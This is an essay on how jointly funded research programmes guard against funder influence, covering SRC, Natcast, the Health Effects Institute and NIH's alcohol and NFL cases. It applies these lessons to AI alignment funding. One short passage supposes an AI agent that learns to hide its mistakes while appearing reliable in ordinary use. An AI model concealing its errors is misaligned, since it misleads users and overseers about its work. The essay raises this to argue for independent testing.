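A researcher applying to the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) starts from a list of research needs that the member companies have identified as common, pre-competitive interests, and states which needs her project would address. She then submits a single page, which has to explain how the work would be useful to the members. If they like it, SRC invites a full proposal. The published criteria put scientific merit first and novelty second. Boise State University's *Semiconductor Research Corporation* tells the university's researchers that members are responsible both for setting out the needs and for selecting the research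 that best meets them.

The larger centers go through a similar process, with DARPA as an additional judge. Under SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021), the companies and DARPA reviewed short papers and invited the best teams to apply for $5 million to $7 million a year. The program's Governing Council then chose the winners. The third of six criteria, after merit and novelty, was the research's impact on the needs of the companies and DARPA. A nonprofit subsidiary of SRC administers the program, but it works under the council's direction and gives researchers little independence from the funders. SRC did require that at least a quarter of each center's faculty be new to SRC funding and at least a quarter be early in their careers. Rules like these make it harder for funders to keep supporting the same people.

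A professor who wins a grant must hold a call with company engineers, called liaisons, at least every four to eight weeks. She also attends an annual review in person and fills out a yearly scorecard. Slides that SRC's head presented at a DARPA meeting list 542 liaisons for 163 faculty members in six research centers, more than three per professor (Younkin, 2023). In JUMP 2.0, the companies place liaisons in the centers. The program's manager, Adam Knapp, told Photonics Media that sponsors could see all research, data and code before publication, build it into products without paying for a license, or ask for a patent.

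The professor must send SRC a draft of any paper at least 60 days before she expects to publish. The call does not mention a right to block the paper. She also has to file patents in promising areas and send SRC her invention disclosures, so the delay probably serves mainly to protect inventions before they become public. An older article from Photonics Media describes the members' usual license as royalty-free, worldwide and non-exclusive, so the university can still license the invention to others.

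MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* warns that the license can also cover background intellectual property, meaning earlier inventions that the new work relies on. If the professor's detector depends on something she patented years ago and she fails to list it before the contract starts, SRC and its members get a free license to that invention too.

The members review each project every year and decide whether to renew it, although they expect most to last three years. The JUMP 2.0 centers are funded for up to five years, and the funders can redirect the work at a checkpoint halfway through.

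### Why company control did little harm

SRC's members have power at all five points of influence, so they are well placed to bury an unwelcome result, but they seldom have a reason to. If the professor reports that her detector catches 99% of tampered chips when it catches only 70%, a company that installs it will ship compromised chips to its customers. Its engineers want the true figure and have the equipment to check it. In this setting, a call every few weeks is more likely to help a company catch a mistake than to help it steer a researcher away from an embarrassing question.

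The concern that company control biases findings rests mostly on an argument about incentives. The studies of Sematech measured spending, profits and productivity, and did not check for such bias. There is stronger evidence that company control affected which research got done and who gained from it, as Sematech's departing members and the smaller chip makers complained. Irwin and Klenow also cite the economist Linda Cohen, who argued that joint ventures with government support concentrate on research whose benefits companies can keep, at the expense of more general work.

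Some questions about chips are also unsafe for chip makers to control. SRC's security call mentions PFAS, a class of persistent chemicals used in chip making, and encourages research into less harmful substitutes. Finding a substitute would help the members, but a project that measured how much PFAS their factories release into rivers would evaluate their conduct and could lead to lawsuits. Security research can create the same conflict. If our professor discovered that a member's best-selling processor leaked passwords, the company would have 60 days' warning and a vote on whether to renew her grant. Funders need to give up much more control over research that evaluates their own products, as when car makers pay for studies of exhaust fumes.

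Many alignment methods are closer to the tamper detector. If several AI companies wanted agents that reliably report their own mistakes, their engineers could help choose the problem, supply examples and follow the work. A government that funded the research with them could reasonably accept terms closer to SRC's than to NSF's, as long as the companies really wanted to know whether the method worked.

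The main difference is that a chip maker can test its chips and find out fairly quickly whether a new process works, while a company can be wrong about an alignment method for much longer. An agent that has learned to hide its mistakes better may look the same in ordinary use as one that makes fewer of them. Customers will be happy with both, so the company learns less from ordinary use and has less reason to look closely. Even a program for building alignment methods would therefore need someone other than the companies to test what it produces.

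Irwin and Klenow's two hypotheses also matter for alignment research. If the AI companies are all working on the same alignment problem, a joint program might mostly save them money. They could learn as much as before, but the public would be paying for research they would have done anyway. Government money would probably add more where a result would help every developer but no single company could profit much from it.

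### The CHIPS Act and the end of Natcast

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for semiconductor research and development, on top of much larger subsidies for factories. It required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center as a consortium of government and industry. The department arranged for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center, and awarded Natcast up to $7.4 billion. A former industry adviser to the department said that part of the idea was to keep long-term research "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding" (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*).

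Natcast signed up 200 companies, universities and other organizations as members and planned three research facilities. In August 2025, after a change of administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the department would not honor the agreement. US law forbids a federal agency to create a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress has specifically authorized it. Lutnick argued that the previous administration had done this with Natcast by choosing the committee that selected its board and supplying draft bylaws that Natcast copied almost word for word. He therefore considered the agreement void from the beginning. He also objected that it lacked the usual "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end an agreement without showing that the other side did anything wrong.

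Zhang reports that the Justice Department had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was legal, but later decided that its reasoning had been flawed. Natcast (2025) replied in a letter to its members that the Commerce Department already reviewed its work weekly, approved its budget and had to approve the release of money for major projects. Natcast had submitted 119 milestones and deliverables since April 2024. It still laid off its employees and closed in September. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that had praised Sematech under an earlier name, reported $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of lost planning in *Semiconductors* (2026).

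SRC was the next to lose federal funding. In January 2025 it had won $285 million to run an institute on digital twins, which are virtual copies of factories and machines used to test changes. More than 100 companies and universities joined. This agreement did allow termination for convenience, and the Commerce Department ended it on those grounds in December. An institute spokesperson said the government had acknowledged that the institute met all its performance targets, according to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled for Durham-based Smart USA* (2025). The institute stopped work in February 2026, and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

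The government withdrew from one agreement that restricted termination and another that allowed it. Better drafting might have slowed the government down, especially if Congress had explicitly authorized Natcast, but neither organization had much else to rely on. Nearly all of Natcast's funding was federal. Sematech could plan to give up its subsidy because its members already paid half the budget and it had years to prepare. A program that depends on one funder is at risk if that funder changes its mind, which is a reason to include company money in a joint program even when a government could afford the whole cost.

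Broken agreements also make the next program harder to start. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), the senior Democrats on the House science committee and its research subcommittee, warned that few companies would willingly work with an agency that "cancels its obligations on a whim". They belong to the opposition, but a former Commerce Department official also told Zhang that companies had spent years helping to plan the center and that many would decide not to engage with whatever replaced it.

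According to GAO, the department has canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided. It now plans to run the national center itself, but as of August 2026 it had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. It has also begun to act more like an investor. Under its new call for proposals, companies may have to give the government shares, royalties or some other return. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it awarded $900 million to three companies, all of which will provide equity. It has continued to fund individual companies since then. In November, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reported an award of up to $38 million to Diraq.

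The government also took 9.9% of Intel in 2025 when it revised the company's factory subsidies, and by mid-July 2026 GAO valued that stake at about $44.6 billion. This may not distort much semiconductor research, since the government already wanted American chip makers to succeed and a false result would not help them. But if a government held a similar stake in an AI company and also paid for tests of the company's models, an honest report of a problem could cost the government billions of dollars.

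## The Health Effects Institute: car makers and the US environmental regulator

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has paid for research into whether vehicle exhaust makes people ill. Its main funders are car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits what vehicles may emit. Unlike most semiconductor research, these studies assess the safety of the car makers' own products, and some have strengthened the case for rules that car makers must obey.

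### Rival studies and a shared institute

In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. EPA and the industry were on poor terms. At a National Academies workshop, Dan Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute, described the research of the period as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding (*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*). In 1978 and 1979, the head of EPA and the industry's chief executives looked for a better way to produce science they could trust, and they launched the institute in 1980.

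Unlike Amazon, the car makers had a legal reason to join. They had to pay for testing anyway, and a study was of little use to them if the regulator refused to believe it.

The two funders also had roughly opposite stakes in the results. Finding that a pollutant is harmful supports stricter limits, which cost car makers money, while finding no harm weakens the case for EPA's rules. NSF and Amazon, by contrast, had both hoped that fairness research would help the public accept AI. When funders want different answers, each has a reason to watch for bias in the other's favor. This is probably the institute's greatest advantage, but it depends on the regulator wanting to regulate.

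### From the five-year plan to the published report

The people who decide whether to fund a study, such as one on whether dust from brakes and tires makes asthma worse, answer to a board of directors. EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both accept the board's members, none of whom may be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints two committees of scientists without needing the sponsors' approval. A car maker that wanted a more sympathetic committee would first need a more sympathetic board, which EPA would also have to accept.

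Her topic first has to fit the institute's five-year plan, and this is where the sponsors have the most say. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) took more than a year to prepare. Staff consulted the sponsors, the committees, outside experts and other organizations, then presented a draft at a public conference. They judged possible topics by five published criteria:

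- how much scientists already know
- how important the topic is for public health
- whether it bears on coming regulations or new technologies
- whether other organizations are already studying it
- whether the institute's work is likely to produce useful findings soon

Brake and tire dust is in the plan, partly because electric cars produce it too.

The Research Committee then writes a call for applications. Sponsors can comment on the draft, but they can't apply for the money or help choose who gets it. Outside experts score the applications, and the committee judges the best ones on scientific merit, fit with the call and whether they would add to a coherent set of studies. A reviewer who has worked with the epidemiologist in the past three years has to leave the room while the others discuss her proposal. The board gives final approval, but it generally defers to the committee on the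 science and checks how the committee reached its decision, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies*.

If an applicant wins a grant, the committee follows her work through progress reports and presentations. Outside auditors inspect the study halfway through if it involves human subjects or is likely to influence regulation. The institute may also bring a sponsor's employee, such as a car maker's brake engineer, on a visit to her laboratory if that person has the most suitable expertise.

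When a researcher finishes her study, she has to write a full report of every analysis she performed, including those that found nothing. The Research Committee's role ends there, according to the Health Effects Institute document *HEI's Research and Review Processes*. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, then considers outside reviewers' comments, asks for revisions and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the report and commentary together, free of charge, with a short statement for nonscientists. The researcher can also publish in journals.

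People who pick a study and supervise it for years have a reason to think well of it, even if no company is involved. A second committee can be more candid. Its commentary is also useful in a political fight, because the institute will already have published the study's weaknesses when critics attack it. And because every study ends in a report, a funder cannot publish only the results it likes, as the drug company in Bero's example did.

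HEI Energy, the institute's program on energy production, uses the same design for research on oil and gas. Its sponsors have included EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. The institute's programs on global and community health had not yet set up review committees in 2025, because they had only recently begun to fund independent research.

The institute states that sponsors play no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing research, but its conflict of interest policy makes an exception for "special reports", which usually survey the existing literature or reexamine important studies by other scientists. People associated with sponsors can act as outside reviewers of these reports if they have unique expertise. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) thanks reviewers from ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and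 EPA for their help with the energy program that year, which is probably an example. Outside reviewers can only comment, and an oil company's scientist may well catch a mistake. Still, the institute's big reviews of the harm done by traffic are special reports, so the exception covers some of the work where the car makers have most at stake.

### Checking the evidence behind the 1997 standards

Checking two studies by other scientists was a hard test of the institute's design. The Harvard Six Cities Study and an American Cancer Society study had both found a higher risk of death among people exposed to more fine particles, the tiny specks in smoke and exhaust that people can breathe deep into their lungs. The studies formed the scientific basis for new US air pollution standards in 1997.

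Lawmakers and industry groups then questioned whether the studies were reliable. The original researchers could not publish all their data because they had to protect the privacy of the people they had studied. Critics could therefore say that the government was basing expensive rules on data that nobody else could see.

EPA, the industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis, according to Greenbaum, and the institute organized one with access to all the data. Its report, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings while protecting the participants' privacy. The industry was in a poor position to dismiss the results because it had asked for the reanalysis and had approved the institute's board.

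The Health Effects Institute says the reanalysis strengthened the scientific case on fine particles and provided a model for later reviews of disputed research. EPA seems to have agreed that it was valuable. The agency's description of a later grant, *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*, lists reanalyses of studies "at the center of important policy decisions" as one of the institute's six goals.

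A reanalysis can find mistakes and show whether a result depends on the statistical methods used. But it uses the same people and much the same measurements as the original, so it can't show whether the result holds in other places or at lower levels of pollution. The institute later funded three teams, chosen by competition, to look for effects of low-level pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The teams finished in 2022 and found associations between pollution and ill health, though their size and how they changed as pollution rose varied within and between the studies. The institute made some of the data public so that others could check the work.

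### What the institute found about its funders' products

The institute's clearest findings about the car makers' products came from two reviews of research on traffic pollution. The first, in 2010, found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, and weaker evidence that it causes several other health problems in children and adults. In 2022, a second panel of experts finished a new review of more than 350 studies conducted between 1980 and 2019, and graded its confidence in the link between long-term exposure and each health problem. The institute said the strength of the evidence and the number of people exposed made traffic pollution an important public health concern that deserved policymakers' attention.

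Some of the institute's newer studies test whether a rule or policy improved people's health. One, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that short-term local measures to reduce traffic jams seemed to do little to prevent adverse birth outcomes, while long-term national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced them. The study thus favored the policy that costs the institute's sponsors more, since car makers have to meet the emissions limits while cities carry out the traffic measures.

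Another study found that school attendance and achievement improved where old diesel school buses had been replaced. The sponsors include the engine makers Cummins and Detroit Diesel. The finding reflects badly on old diesel engines, but it also gives school districts a reason to buy new ones, so an engine maker might welcome it.

The oil and gas program published its first research reports in 2025. Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto led a study of sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado, which found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around those sites. A second team, led by Jeffrey Collett of Colorado State University, measured air quality and noise at operations in Colorado. Its results were more favorable to the industry, suggesting that the state's 2,000-foot buffer around extraction sites helps protect nearby residents.

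These results show that the institute publishes findings unwelcome to its funders, though they cannot show how many awkward questions were left out of its plans.

It also helps that car makers share the blame for the harms the institute finds. The 2025–2030 plan is organized around types of vehicle, fuels and pollutants, and doesn't propose to compare one maker's cars with another's. When the institute reports that traffic worsens asthma, none of the 19 vehicle and engine makers that sponsor it loses customers to a rival. A company would be less willing to fund a study that named its own product as the worst on the market, so this design would be harder to use for testing individual AI models.

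### The 1986 review and three objections

After six years, Congress asked its auditors, the GAO, to review the institute. *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that the research was of high quality and that there was no reason to stop the funding. EPA and industry officials both considered the work credible and objective. They were also paying for it, but their opinions matter more than funders' opinions usually do, because the two sides had founded the institute when neither believed the other's studies. The auditors also noted that EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, because industry paid half the cost.

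The review was less positive about speed and relevance. The institute had completed four of its 49 projects, which had a total estimated cost of $15 million. EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current regulatory and policy questions, so up to 56% may not have been. GAO suggested more open dialogue between EPA and the institute so that they could agree on more of the projects. That would make the research more useful to EPA, but it would also give a funder more influence over topics.

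The institute can still be slow. It set up a committee on oil and gas in 2015, started the energy program in 2019, awarded the program's first research money in 2022 and published its first research reports in 2025. It moved much faster on COVID-19, calling for studies of the disease and air pollution in May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But the institute was still reviewing a report on COVID-19 and air pollution in California at the end of 2025.

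Audits and a second committee take time, but the institute would probably answer that it was founded to replace quick studies that nobody trusts. Researchers can also publish without waiting for the institute, and they drew 140 journal articles from 19 of its recent reports. Old results stay useful because vehicles remain on the road for many years and EPA keeps returning to the same pollutants. EPA's most recent scientific assessments of four of these pollutants cited 38 of the institute's reports.

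A more serious objection is that the sponsors help shape the institute's five-year plan and then use it to decide whether to renew their funding. The institute's staff know that a plan full of unwelcome topics could lead a sponsor to withdraw. In the plan, the institute even promises to stay flexible enough to address its sponsors' emerging needs.

The institute replies that sponsors only advise, along with many others, and that its committees set the final priorities. A car maker also cannot easily punish a researcher for a paper it dislikes, because the institute pays her and her grant may end before the next five-year renewal. The pressure falls on the institute as a whole, so I expect it to be more cautious about its overall direction than about any single result. The published studies are consistent with this.

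The last objection is that the institute takes no policy positions. It probably knows as much as anyone about what exhaust does to children's lungs, yet it won't recommend a limit. Greenbaum said the board feared that if the institute took a position, people would read its later results as a defense of that position. Taking sides would also make it hard to keep both funders. The institute still cares about policy, and Greenbaum counted its work as a failure if nobody used it to make better decisions.

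In practice, it is hard to separate informing regulation from endorsing it. The Health Effects Institute's commentaries discuss what each study means for regulation, and its staff and researchers have briefed industry and state legislative officials who were deciding how far oil and gas wells should be from homes. It describes Hystad's findings as "adding to the large body of evidence in support of such regulations", which comes close to endorsing them.

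### EPA's smaller share since 2025

EPA paid the institute $25 million for each of three successive five-year periods. It made the first award in January 2011, as Pollution Online's *EPA Awards $25M To Improve Air Quality* (2011) reported. The second ran from 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, and the third ended in March 2025.

The next grant began five months later, in September 2025, and is worth $15 million over five years, a 40% cut before inflation. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award data, lists the whole amount as obligated, meaning EPA has formally committed it. Under the grant's terms, the institute's committees still handle selection and review. EPA expects one call for applications a year and 20 to 40 studies in total.

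The money now comes from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation. EPA's Office of Research and Development handled the earlier partnership, but in July 2025 the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that EPA would close that office. The Senate appropriations committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill to protect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump EPA Cuts and Layoffs Rejected by Senate Spending Panel* (2025). EPA also asked Congress to cut its research programs from $501.4 million to $299 million for fiscal year 2026. The House committee proposed to accept that figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development*. So the institute kept its grant while EPA was trying to shrink its own research by about the same proportion.

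The institute's accounts, from its 2025 annual report, show how its income had already shifted before the new grant began.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution program | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Total, including other income | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

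EPA's total payments rose because it spent more on energy research, even though its support for the main program fell by almost half. Part of that fall is probably because the old grant ended in March. The institute spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets dropped from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

EPA's new grant averages $3 million a year, down from $5 million, which puts the even split between the funders at risk. If the car makers keep paying what they paid before, they will supply most of the money for research on their own products. If they reduce their payments to match EPA's, the split survives, but the institute loses $2 for every dollar EPA withdraws, the reverse of the bargain GAO praised in 1986. The accounts combine car makers' and oil companies' contributions, so they don't show how even the split in the main program was before the cut.

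EPA's interests may be changing as well. The federal record lists the new grant under three of the agency's goals: clean air, land and water; restoring "American energy dominance"; and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". A regulator that prioritizes the last two shares more interests with the car makers than the EPA of 1980 did, and has less reason to object if the research begins to favor them. The board and the two committees would then have to protect the research without much help from the rivalry between the funders.

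## The alcohol trial and the football league's brain research at the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, has shared costs with industry through an intermediary, as the Environmental Protection Agency has. In two cases in the 2010s, the written rules gave donors no say in the research, but the intermediary did little to keep them away from it. Alcohol companies agreed to pay for most of a trial of moderate drinking after discussing its design with officials and researchers. The National Football League (NFL) pledged money for brain research, then objected to a scientist NIH had chosen.

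### What the foundation can do for a donor

The intermediary is the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a nonprofit that Congress created to raise private money for the agency's work. The foundation can look for donors, bring partners together, help plan and administer a program, and pass the money to NIH. It also manages drug research partnerships between NIH and pharmaceutical companies.

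An NIH institute that wants to work with a donor files a request, and a joint committee of NIH and the foundation reviews it. Under criteria that NIH drafted in 2018, the partner's mission must not conflict with NIH's, and the institute must have a plan for any conflict of interest. Donors can give for a specific purpose, as the drink companies did for a single trial, or without restrictions, as the NFL did.

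NIH, not the donor, has authority over who gets a grant and how the study is run. The foundation is an intermediary between the donor and the scientists, and the NZ Herald described it as a supposed "firewall between industry and researchers".

### One drink a day for six years

In many studies, people who drink a little have less heart disease than people who don't drink. But some of those studies count former drinkers as abstainers, and people often give up alcohol because they are ill. Studies that correct for this find less benefit or none. Nobody had run a long trial that randomly assigned people to drink or abstain.

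The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial, or MACH15, attempted to settle the question. Kenneth Mukamal, a Harvard scientist, led it with support from NIH's National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism. *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mukamal, 2017) describes a plan to recruit about 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease, at up to 20 sites around the world. Half would have one drink a day and half none, for an average of six years. The researchers would then compare how many in each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke caused by a blockage, a hospital stay for angina or a procedure to open a blocked artery.

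The project would have taken ten years and cost about $100 million. NIH committed $20 million, and the foundation raised $67.7 million in private donations, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). The donors included Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard (Healio, 2018).

### What the trial could have detected

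The main scientific objection was that the trial was large and long enough to detect a benefit to the heart but not an increase in cancer. The protocol (the trial's written plan) has enough detail for a rough check of this objection.

Mukamal expected about 2.6% of participants a year to die or have one of the listed heart problems or strokes, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting an 18% reduction. With 3,900 people in each group, an 18% reduction would mean about 470 cases among the drinkers over six years, compared with about 560 among the abstainers. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

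Breast cancer is much rarer. The protocol cites studies that link one drink a day to a risk about 10% higher. About half the participants would be women, or 1,950 in each group. If four in every 1,000 women normally develop breast cancer each year, the trial would find about 47 cases among the abstainers and 52 among the drinkers over six years. Chance could easily hide or reverse a difference of five. Cancers also grow slowly, so many might not appear in that time.

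The plan excluded anyone whose mother or sister had needed surgery or chemotherapy for breast cancer, which made the disease even rarer among participants. The main outcome also left out heart failure, another possible harm. Barry Kramer, who directed cancer prevention at the National Cancer Institute and reviewed the plan for NIH, wrote that the trial was "set to show the benefit while missing the harm".

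Most of these choices can be reasonably defended. It would have been hard to justify giving alcohol every day to women at high risk of breast cancer. The clinics would have recorded cancers, serious falls and hospital stays for heart failure, and an independent board could have recommended stopping the trial if the drinkers were being harmed. The main outcome included deaths from any cause, so it would have counted fatal cancers. A somewhat larger trial would still have been too small to reliably detect a 10% rise in breast cancer. On the assumptions above, a trial would need roughly 140,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

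The trial was a sensible way to find out whether a daily drink prevents heart attacks, but it could not show that a daily drink is safe. In 2016 the researchers, including Mukamal, acknowledged to grant reviewers that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects". But Rabin reports in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking* that in February 2015 Mukamal and officials at the alcohol institute had edited an e-mail to an industry group so that it promised an important finding "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

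### What happened before the competition opened

That e-mail was part of a long effort to win the companies' support. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analyzed messages from June 2013 to February 2015 that NIH had released. Two researchers started the contact by approaching Diageo, which brought in two trade associations. The International Center for Alcohol Policies, a nonprofit sponsored by drink producers, then gathered questions from other companies and arranged calls with the researchers and NIH officials. Officials thought the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without the industry's money.

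The companies asked about nearly every part of the design, including the number of participants, whether breast cancer would be an outcome, and how the researchers would communicate bad results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be better, and Carlsberg proposed sites in Russia, China and Denmark. The trial later had a site in Copenhagen but none in Russia or China.

In a December 2014 call, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish negative or mixed results. Mukamal said yes, then added, "We are not enrolling people of high risk for breast cancer." The exclusion protected participants, but it also served to reassure a possible donor.

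NIH officials also made a commercial case for the trial. In a June 2013 business plan, they noted that once the results were public, the industry could use them to support whatever claims it chose. Dyer (2018) reported in *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* that officials also told executives the trial could provide the level of evidence needed to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet.

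Company money made the trial affordable. Executives repeatedly sought reassurance that the alcohol institute would have a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. NIH's involvement would therefore have made the results more useful to the companies.

It is harder to tell how much the companies changed the design. Mitchell and colleagues describe many questions and suggestions but don't trace a harmful change to any one company's demand. They argue that the process itself was biased because officials and researchers had to convince companies that the design served their commercial interests. That seems right, because a researcher who needs $60 million from drink companies has a strong reason not to propose a trial they would refuse to fund. The companies can therefore influence the design without asking for anything.

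Some officials hid these contacts from their colleagues and from the foundation. Before a meeting in 2013, one wrote that a senior official who would attend knew "NOTHING about the possible funding source", and that they should keep it that way for now. In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that the foundation was starting to seek industry money for an alcohol trial. The later investigation, quoted by MDedge, found that one senior member of the institute's staff had been unaware of any such plan.

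NIH still had to hold a competition for the grant. But NIH (2018) later acknowledged that two or three researchers on Mukamal's team, who went on to lead the trial, had given officials extensive advice as they wrote the call for proposals. The institute also did not present the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where other scientists could have learned about it.

In June 2017, Mukamal signed a protocol under which private funders would have "no role in any aspect" of conducting the trial, including its design. By then, the companies had been commenting on the design for up to four years.

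### The 2018 review

The New York Times raised concerns about the drink companies' involvement in July 2017. The trial began enrolling people in February 2018, and a month later the newspaper published a fuller account based on e-mails and travel records. Francis Collins, the NIH director, then ordered two reviews, one by the agency's management office and one by a working group of his outside advisory committee.

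The working group reported in June that the early and frequent contact with industry cast doubt on whether the planning had been impartial, that officials had effectively steered the money to a researcher they had already picked, and that the design might be unable to detect harms. It also found that officials and companies appeared to have intentionally framed the science to favor a health benefit.

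The advisory committee voted unanimously to end the trial, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*, and Collins ended it on June 15, 2018. By then, 105 people had taken part, and the trial had spent $4 million of public money and $11.8 million from donors. Williams reported in *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study* that Anheuser-Busch InBev had already withdrawn its $15 million commitment.

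Mukamal defended the trial's scientific integrity. He had earlier told The New York Times that he had "literally no contact with the alcohol industry" while planning it, but the working group's report documented his conference calls with alcohol companies and the memos he wrote to answer their concerns.

The trial had produced no results when Collins stopped it, so none had been falsified. He stopped it because people would not have believed its findings. MPR News (2018) reported that he asked whether the findings could have "sufficient credibility to influence anybody's decision-making". Any finding in alcohol's favor would have been suspect, so even companies that hoped for one had little to gain from continuing. The question about moderate drinking and heart disease remained open.

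The intermediary had also made the companies' money harder to see. The trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, named only the alcohol institute as sponsor. The foundation's website mentioned the five manufacturers, but the trial's website did not. A potential volunteer could have read the registry and the trial's website without learning that drink companies were paying for most of the study.

### The football league and a study of brain disease

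The NFL could influence brain research at NIH without shaping a study in advance. In 2012, it had promised the foundation an unrestricted gift of $30 million for research on injuries that affect athletes. The league had a large stake in the subject because repeated blows to the head can lead to chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease that doctors could confirm only after death.

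In 2015, NIH chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University to look for ways to diagnose CTE in living patients. Such a test could have shown how many current and former players had the disease. Stern had also criticized the league. The league objected to the selection, and NIH ended up paying for the study itself.

This became public in December 2015, when ESPN's *Outside the Lines* reported that the league had reversed a commitment to fund the study. Both the league and the foundation denied that the league had intervened, according to 6abc's *Congress members ask NFL why it attempted to intervene in research*. The foundation was therefore defending a donor, although it was supposed to protect NIH's decisions from donors.

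Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a report on their investigation in 2016. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the report confirmed that the league had tried to use its gift as leverage to steer money away from a critic, although its agreement with NIH clearly gave it no say in choosing grants. ABC7 News reported that Walter Koroshetz, who directed NIH's neurological research institute, told the investigators he knew of no other case in which a private donor had tried to intervene in the agency's choice of grants.

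The league rejected the allegations. It said it had raised its concerns through the appropriate channels, and complained that the report made allegations about doctors affiliated with the league who had not been spoken to. Republicans on the same committee gave the league some support in September 2016, when they sent a 21-page letter asking the health department's inspector general to review whether NIH and the foundation had followed proper procedures. They suggested that NIH officials had engaged with the league throughout the process, according to Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru (2016), in *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*.

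The two parties' accounts can both be true. The league had no right to a say in the selection, but if officials kept consulting it, the league could reasonably have thought they wanted its opinion. A donor that disagrees with a choice may also have a legitimate scientific concern, so an agency needs a way to hear such concerns without letting the donor make its funding depend on them.

The agreement ended in 2017 with about half of the league's money unspent.

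### Why a ban on choosing projects was not enough

The alcohol trial went wrong mainly in the choice of topic and the design of the study, before any proposals arrived, so the ban on donor involvement came too late to matter. Once officials had agreed on a trial with the companies and written the call for proposals with the researchers they wanted, merit review could do little more than decide whether the plan was good science. Reviewers could not, for example, choose a trial focused on cancer if nobody had been invited to propose one.

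Yochai Benkler warned that Amazon could frame fairness research even without selecting the projects. The alcohol trial is a clearer example of framing, because in the e-mails researchers and officials explained to companies how the trial's question and design would suit them.

The football league had influence during selection and payment. It could not overrule NIH's choice, and Stern's team got its grant. But the league could decline to pay, which left NIH with less money for other research. If officials later had to choose between two equally good proposals, one from another critic of the league, they would know that funding the critic might cost the program several million dollars.

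Calling the money a gift gave little protection against this. The University of Illinois defines a gift as irrevocable, but a donor can still withhold money it has only promised, as Anheuser-Busch InBev did when it withdrew from the alcohol trial.

The foundation could not have prevented either problem by itself. The alcohol institute's staff dealt with the companies before the foundation was involved. Reviewers later found nothing wrong with the foundation's formal agreement for the trial, so its paperwork could be in order even though companies influenced the trial without going through the foundation. In the football dispute, the foundation had to administer the agreement and keep a $30 million donor satisfied, and an intermediary that depends on donors may hesitate to confront one.

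### What NIH changed

In December 2018, NIH told its advisory committee how it would respond to the alcohol trial. Most of the changes concerned the period before a competition opens:

- Institutes would have to discuss planned calls for proposals in a public session.
- Outside scientists could attend workshops that inform a call, but should not help write it.
- NIH would open those workshops to the public online where practical, or at least publish the slides, a summary and the names of the people who took part.
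- Staff who asked the foundation to work with a donor would have to describe their earlier contacts with that donor, including how often they had talked.

NIH also set out the principle that it must make the final decisions about a trial's design and data analysis. Program officers, the staff who manage grants, should not advocate for particular scientists. Institute directors would have to check their institutes' partnerships from the past two years. NIH would keep a central record of donors that an institute had turned down for reasons such as reputation, so that a rejected donor couldn't quietly try another institute.

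These rules would have made the alcohol trial harder to arrange. Other scientists would have heard about the plan at a public session and could have asked why cancer was not among the main outcomes. The new questions about donors are a weaker safeguard because staff report their own contacts, and the officials who hid the companies' involvement from their colleagues might also have left it out of their answers.

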